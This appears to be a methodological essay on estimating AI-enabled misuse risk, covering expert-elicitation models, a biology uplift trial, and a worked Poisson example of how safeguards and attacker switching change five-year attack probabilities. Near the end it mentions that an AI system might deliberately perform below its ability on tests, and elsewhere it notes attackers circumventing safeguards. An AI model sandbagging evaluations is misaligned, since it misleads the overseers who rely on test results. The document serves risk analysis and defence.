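The SaferAI models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading systems. They suggested that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They also left out improvements in defence because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

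A single factor for access would represent a safeguard as stopping some attackers and leaving the rest unchanged. But blocked attackers might turn to another AI system, another target or another kind of attack. Each scenario fixes the type of attacker, target and method in advance, so the model cannot represent an attacker switching between scenarios. This limits the models' usefulness for deciding where to spend money on defence, which is the first use the method paper lists and the one for which the committee considered fixed choice probabilities most misleading.

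Murray and colleagues acknowledged that more people would probably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, and that they did not model this connection. Suppose the experts think two cases are equally likely: 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success each, or 300 attempts with a 30% chance. The expected number of successes is 10 in the first case and 90 in the second, for an average of 50. Drawing the two factors separately gives an average of 200 × 20% = 40.

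Righetti's model represents a response of this kind with a number chosen by judgement. Righetti assumes that the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try in a given year doubles once AI systems become good coaches. With the model's central values, that assumption accounts for roughly two-fifths of the estimated risk with AI. Righetti rated the evidence on how many people would try as low, noted that experts disagree about it, and suggested that national security agencies might have private data. The committee wanted DHS to calculate this type of input from the attacker's aims and options.

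The Forecasting Research Institute asked its respondents for new probabilities under different safeguards. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had proposed the same remedy to DHS in 2008, and it works for a handful of scenarios. But each expert then judges privately how attackers would respond, and nobody can check that reasoning. Unlike adversarial risk analysis, none of these models derives an attacker's choices from possible aims and beliefs.

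### Where the experts' disagreement goes

SaferAI's simulation draws its values from one expert at a time, with every expert equally likely, so the final distribution is a mixture of the experts' beliefs. If one expert expects small losses and another expects enormous ones, the range covers both.

Righetti's report instead charts the median of its reviewers' answers for each percentile. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters estimated the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the risk. For the annual probability of an epidemic, their median figures were 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) without AI help and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with it, slightly below Righetti's own. Such a summary can hide disagreement among the reviewers.

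| | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Median of the answers | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The bottom row repeats the second reviewer's opinion. The other two reviewers think the true value almost certainly lies outside that range, and their central estimates differ by a factor of 100. A mixture of the three opinions would range from below 0.01% to above 1%.

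Taking the median of single probabilities loses the same information. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 2% and 10%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean 2.5%. The median limits the effect of one eccentric answer, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the mean. When the answers differ widely, the choice between median and mean can change the result more than anything else in the model.

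Keeping the disagreement between experts helps only if they really differ. Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated specialists on the ransomware model, which both groups had estimated. The simulated specialists agreed with one another more closely than the humans did. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The ranges in the other eight models, which rely only on simulated specialists, may therefore be too narrow.

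The human experts' ranges also had faults. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they take the others' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from the average. A mixture includes these opinions without any judgment about who is right.

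In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models showed AI *reducing* the risk. Murray and colleagues gave two reasons. The simulated specialists thought that current AI might mislead capable attackers, and they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the mean as one-sixth of (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value). For example, a baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100 has a mean of 23.5. If the specialists raise the best guess to 12 but narrow the range to between 5 and 25, the mean falls to 13. The estimated risk would drop by 45% although the specialists thought that AI made the attack worse.

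The uplift charts also show less of the ignorance than they appear to. Each bar spans the middle half of the simulated values with AI, divided by the average baseline, so uncertainty about the baseline does not widen it. For the human experts, a few very high values pulled the average uplift above the top of the bar.

### A trial that shows both layers

Most of the models' inputs are judgements, but a few experiments have measured uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI chatbots. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77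 people with AI (5.2%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These counts depend on chance and on two unknown success rates. If the true rate for a group of 77 were 6%, chance alone would produce two to eight completions in about nine out of ten such trials, so a difference of one person is very weak evidence that the rates differ. The rates are fixed features of these people, tools and tasks, so uncertainty about them is epistemic.

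A simple calculation can separate the two uncertainties. Suppose that before the trial every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible. After four successes in 77 attempts, the average of the plausible rates is 5/79 = 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Now suppose a new group of similar people tries with the same AI systems.

| People in the new group | Expected completions | Variance from chance | Variance from ignorance | Ignorance's share |
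|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.0007 | 1% |
| 77 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 59 | 741 | 93% |

Chance and ignorance of the rate contribute about equally to the uncertainty in a forecast for a group as large as the original one, but for 1,000 people most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the rate.

The ratio between the groups' success rates measures uplift. Hong and colleagues calculated a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval expresses ignorance about the true ratio, and it is wide because there were so few successes. They then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is for a task that the trial did not include, so the interval should also cover real differences between tasks.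 A larger trial would reduce ignorance about the average effect but not those differences. The probability that the factor exceeds 1 is 85.5%, which expresses confidence that AI helps on a typical task, not the share of people it helps.

Uplift measured task by task is a poor guide to uplift over a whole attack sequence unless the modeller knows who succeeds at each step. Multiplying the factor of 1.42 across three tasks gives 2.9, but Hong and colleagues' own model put the factor for completing the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Their model included differences in skill between participants, which can explain the gap. If the same few capable people pass every task, helping them with a task they would have passed anyway adds nothing.

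Hong and colleagues warned that so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing it, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. Participants had to choose materials from a list but did not have to obtain them or set up a laboratory, and the tasks did not form one continuous project. Heavier chatbot use did not predict success at the one task where the researchers could test this, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

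The AI systems came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and dated from mid-2025. Two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The results therefore provide little evidence about later systems, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against using them as an estimate of the worst case. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 assumes the same tools, so it does not include ignorance about later ones. A modeller who uses it in a forecast for 2028 has to widen it by judgement.

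Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had said in advance that AI would count as a good laboratory coach if it enabled 10 percentage points more science graduates to succeed in a trial. The trial found a difference of −1.4 points, and a rough calculation from its counts gives a 95% interval of about −9 to +6. Mid-2025 systems therefore appear to have fallen short in this trial, although it was shorter than the one Righetti described, used different tasks and had mostly undergraduate participants.

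Before seeing the trial's results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the sequence without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the experienced forecasters came closer to the results than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most respondents then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that this risk would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, which suggests that they expected other obstacles to remain.

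Their estimates of the outbreak risk also moved much closer together. The respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may have come from copying rather than a real reduction in ignorance.

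## A worked AI misuse estimate with the two uncertainties kept apart

The published models either leave out the randomness of attacks or combine it with ignorance in a single number. Separating the two takes little computation, as a model with three inputs can show. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year on average, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without AI. AI multiplies this chance by an uplift factor, which is the same for every attempt because everyone can use the same systems. Nobody knows the factor, but specialists think there is a 50% probability that it is 1, meaning that AI does not help, a 40% probability that it is 2, and a 10% probability that it is 10.

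The number of attempts in a year and the success of each one are random. The factor is a fixed but unknown number, so the uncertainty about it is ignorance. The example treats the 20 attempts and the 0.5% as known, although real analysts would be unsure of both. It also assumes that AI affects only the chance of success. In SaferAI's cyber report, Barrett, Murray and colleagues call an increase in that chance "efficacy uplift" and separate it from "volume uplift", which means more attacks, and "target uplift", which means larger and better-defended victims.

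If the factor is *u*, successful attacks happen at an average rate of 20 × 0.5% × *u* = 0.1*u* a year. Their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one success in *t* years is

1 − exp(−0.1 × *u* × *t*).

| Uplift factor | Probability | Expected successes a year | At least one success in a year | At least one in five years | Five or more in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
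| 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 39.3% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 18.1% | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | | 0.23 | 18.3% | 54.9% | 5.8% |

The first three rows differ because of ignorance about the factor, and the last row is their average, weighted by probability. A factor of 10 is unlikely, but it accounts for 43% of the expected successes and almost all of the chance of five or more.

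### Two shortcuts that overstate the five-year risk

An analyst who has only the one-year average, 18.3%, might compound it over five years and get 1 − (1 − 0.183)⁵ = 63.7%, almost 9 percentage points too high. Another might replace the unknown factor with its mean, 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.3. The rate is then 0.23 successes a year, and the chance of at least one in five years is 68.3%.

The 68.3% figure would be correct if the factor were drawn separately for each attempt from the three possibilities. The 63.7% figure would be correct if all attempts in a year shared one factor and a new one were drawn each year. In the model, one factor applies to every attempt in all five years, so successes cluster, as they generally do when attempts share an unknown. If the factor is 10, the attackers will probably succeed several times, and the successes after the first do not raise the chance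 of at least one success.

Using the mean factor gives the right expected number of successes in five years, 1.15. But it puts the chance of five or more at 0.7% instead of 5.8%, which could mislead officials who have to prepare for many attacks.

The 54.9% figure assumes that uplift stays the same for five years, which is hard to believe for real AI systems while developers keep releasing more capable ones. But the factors in successive years are still related, because a system that greatly helps attackers this year will probably have successors that help them too. If the three probabilities held for each year separately, the answer would lie between 54.9% and 63.7%. If analysts expected uplift to grow, the answer could be higher than both, and they would have to draw a sequence of five yearly factors instead of a single factor.

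### Learning from a year without a success

Suppose the first year passes without a successful attack. The chance of this was 90.5% if the factor is 1, 81.9% if it is 2 and 36.8% if it is 10. Averaged over the three factors, it was 81.7%. The probability that the factor is 10 therefore falls from 10% to

0.10 × 36.8% / 81.7% = 4.5%.

| Years without a success so far | Factor is 1 | Factor is 2 | Factor is 10 | Chance of a success in the next year |
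|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 55.4% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 38.8% | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 36.9% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 34.8% | 0.4% | 12.7% |

The quiet year reduces only the ignorance. The chance of a success in the second year is still 63.2% if the factor is 10 and 9.5% if it is 1. The last column falls because the high factor has become less likely. That fall also explains the gap between 63.7% and 54.9%, since compounding uses 18.3% for every year, while the correct calculation uses the column's falling figures.

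The estimate changes much more if at least one attack succeeds in the first year. The probability that the factor is 10 then rises to 34.5%, and the chance of a success in the second year rises to 31.4%.

Quiet years rule out high rates far more quickly than they distinguish between low ones. In *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, Kipping (2021) uses the same Poisson formula to study how often an unexplained signal from the sky recurs, and notes that quiet spells much longer than the average gap between events are improbable. With a factor of 10, the average gap is one year, so three quiet years are strong evidence against that factor. With factors of 1 and 2, the average gaps are ten years and five years, and it would take 23 quiet years to increase the odds of a factor of 1 over a factor of 2 tenfold.

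This limits a test that Murray and colleagues propose. They argue that numerical predictions are easier to check than words such as "significantly", because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly statistics, someone should review the model. That works for common crimes such as ransomware. For the rare attacks in this example, more than a third of years would still pass without a successful attack after a tenfold rise in risk. Murray and colleagues also warn that AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to one generation of AI systems. A year without a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence about later systems than about those in use that year.

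Analysts also cannot tell from quiet years which input was wrong, because the rate of success depends only on the product of the number of attempts, the baseline chance and the factor. If there were really 5 attempts a year instead of 20, a quiet year would be more likely whatever the factor, and analysts who were sure of the 20 would wrongly conclude that AI helps less than they had feared. Counting failed attempts would help to tell these explanations apart, but many are never discovered.

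### Attackers who react to a safeguard

Suppose the developer of the leading AI system adds a safeguard that stops half of all attempts. The rate of success halves for every factor, and the chance of at least one success in five years falls from 54.9% to 36.0%. If half of the stopped attempts move to another tool with the same uplift, there are 15 attempts a year instead of 10, and the chance is 46.5%. As in the two-route example, an analyst who ignores this reaction overstates the safeguard's benefit, here by a factor of more than two.

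The 36.0% is also suspicious because it is lower than 39.3%, the risk if AI gave attackers no help. A safeguard can remove that help, but it can lower the risk below 39.3% only if some people who would have tried without AI give up because an AI system refused to help them.

| What the stopped attackers do | At least one success in five years |
|---|---|
| All give up | 36.0% |
| Half move to an equally helpful tool, half give up | 46.5% |
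| All carry on without AI | 50.1% |
| Half move to an equally helpful tool, half carry on without AI | 52.8% |
| All move to an equally helpful tool | 54.9% |

AI companies have reported cases of attackers continuing after a model refused to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help, as part of a wider effort that used AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more and more of the malicious users OpenAI caught appeared to use several AI models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), sophisticated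 and persistent attackers continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them.

These cases show that some attackers switch, but they are weak evidence of how many do. They involve organised operations with staff and money, and a lone attacker may be easier to discourage. The main evidence in the Japanese case is the user's own account.

The 46.5% depends little on the assumption that the other tool is equally helpful. If the other tool gave no help at all, the figure would fall only to 43.5%, because attackers who switch would still have the baseline chance of success. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that users can remove the safeguards from these models much more easily, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put their lag behind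 the leading closed models at less than a year.

The share of attempts that a safeguard stops can be estimated from the delay it causes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring how long a paid team needs to get around the safeguards, and comparing the delay with the time that attackers are willing to spend. Suppose an attempt takes 60 days with unrestricted access to the AI system and the safeguards add 30 days. If half of the people who would spend 60 days would not spend 90, the safeguards stop half of all attempts. The paper's model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year, and its attackers either persist with the same AI system or run out of time, without switching to another tool. These simplifications matter less for the paper's purpose than for this estimate, because its safety threshold concerns expected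 harm.

The fraction of stopped attackers who will switch is a shared unknown. If analysts think it equally likely that all of them switch and that none do, the chance of at least one success is the average of 54.9% and 36.0%, or 45.4%. This is close to the 46.5% for a known fraction of one half, but the two situations call for different responses. When the fraction is unknown, finding out what happened to people stopped by earlier safeguards could show whether the new one lowers the chance of a success by 19 percentage points or not at all.

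### Steps for another modeller

The example is small enough to solve with a formula. A model with more inputs needs a nested simulation, and the steps are the same:

1. State the event, the period and the decision that the estimate is for. Here the event is at least one successful attack in five years, and the decision is whether to require the safeguard.
2. For each input, ask whether someone could in principle find out its value before the attempts take place. If so, the uncertainty is ignorance, and if not, it is randomness.
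3. For each unknown, write down what shares it: one attempt, all the attempts in a year, or every attempt in the period.
4. Assign probabilities to the possible values of each unknown, and record the reasons.
5. In the outer loop, draw one value for each unknown and hold it fixed for everything that shares it. With only three possible factors, it is simpler to run each one and weight the results afterwards.
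6. In the inner loop, draw the number of attempts for each year, remove those that the safeguard stops, add back those that switch, and draw a success or failure for each attempt. Simulate many five-year periods. With 10,000 of them, the typical error is about half a percentage point.
7. Record the results separately for every pass of the outer loop, and average them only at the end.
8. Repeat the calculation with different probabilities for the unknowns, and with the shared unknowns drawn afresh each year. Report any conclusion that changes.
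9. After each year, update the probabilities from step 4 with what happened, and run the model again.

Standard software such as Oracle's simulation tool Crystal Ball or mc2d, a package for the statistical language R, can run the loops, but the analyst has to decide which inputs belong in which loop.

The third step is the easiest for modellers to neglect. Murray and colleagues give an example of a shared unknown that would affect all their scenarios. Tests may underestimate what AI systems can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or because a system deliberately performed below its ability. They expect that the probability of such an underestimate would matter more than any other input if a model included it.

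The results of the example fit into three sentences:

The chance of at least one successful attack in the next five years is about 55%. The proposed safeguard would lower it to about 47% if half of the people it stops switch to an equally helpful tool and the rest give up. The 55% is a weighted average of 39% if AI does not help attackers (probability 50%), 63% if it doubles their chance of success (40%) and 99% if it multiplies that chance by ten (10%). The 50%, 40% and 10% are expert judgements, which would change after a trial of how much AI helps attackers or several years without a successful attack, but no trial could predict which attempt will succeed.

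An official who has to decide today can act on the first sentence, but one who could pay for a trial before deciding needs the other two.

### Whether guessed probabilities are worth using

The most serious objection to the model is that the 50%, 40% and 10% are themselves guesses. The EPA accepts simulation as a viable tool for analysing variability and uncertainty "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", and three round numbers from specialists are not adequate data. The largest trial's interval for uplift on a single task, 0.74 to 2.62, does not rule out a factor of 10 for later AI systems, because the trial concerned systems from mid-2025. Ferson would probably report only that the five-year chance lies between 39% and 99%, and even the 99% assumes that the factor cannot exceed 10.

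A critic can't see these guesses in an average, but can vary them in a model with a separate layer for ignorance and see how the estimate changes. Suppose three specialists disagree about how likely the factor of 10 is, but agree that a factor of 1 is 1.25 times as likely as a factor of 2.

| Probability that the factor is 10 | Success in the first year | At least one success in five years | Five or more in five years | Success in the sixth year, after five quiet years |
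|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 54.9% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 64.8% | 16.9% | 12.6% |

All three specialists should expect at least a 50% chance of a success within five years. This follows from the baseline and barely depends on the disputed guess about uplift. The chance of five or more successes depends almost entirely on that guess, so a government should not buy supplies for five attacks based on the 5.8% estimate without more evidence about uplift. The averages alone do not show which conclusion is firmer.

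The last column shows the specialists' estimates for the next year converging, from 15 percentage points apart at the start to 0.3 after five years without a success. Even someone who refused to guess would move in the same direction. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) works out the case in which every possible rate seems equally plausible at first. After *T* years without an event, the expected rate is 1/*T* a year. That is one success a year after one quiet year, compared with 0.18 in the three-factor model, and 0.2 a year after five, compared with 0.13. The initial guesses matter much less as quiet years accumulate, provided that the factor stays the same in the meantime.

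Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. This is reasonable if the people who use the model can see which parts are uncertain. Clymer and colleagues also warn that estimates which always assume the worst may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason, which is a reason not to simply set the factor to 10.

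Separating randomness from ignorance does not correct for a list of possible factors that omits the true one. If the true factor is 50, this model will always give it zero probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. After a year with five successful attacks, the model would instead put almost all the probability on a factor of 10. A modeller should therefore give a small probability to factors larger than any specialist expects, and treat an outcome that is improbable under every listed factor as a reason to rebuild the model.
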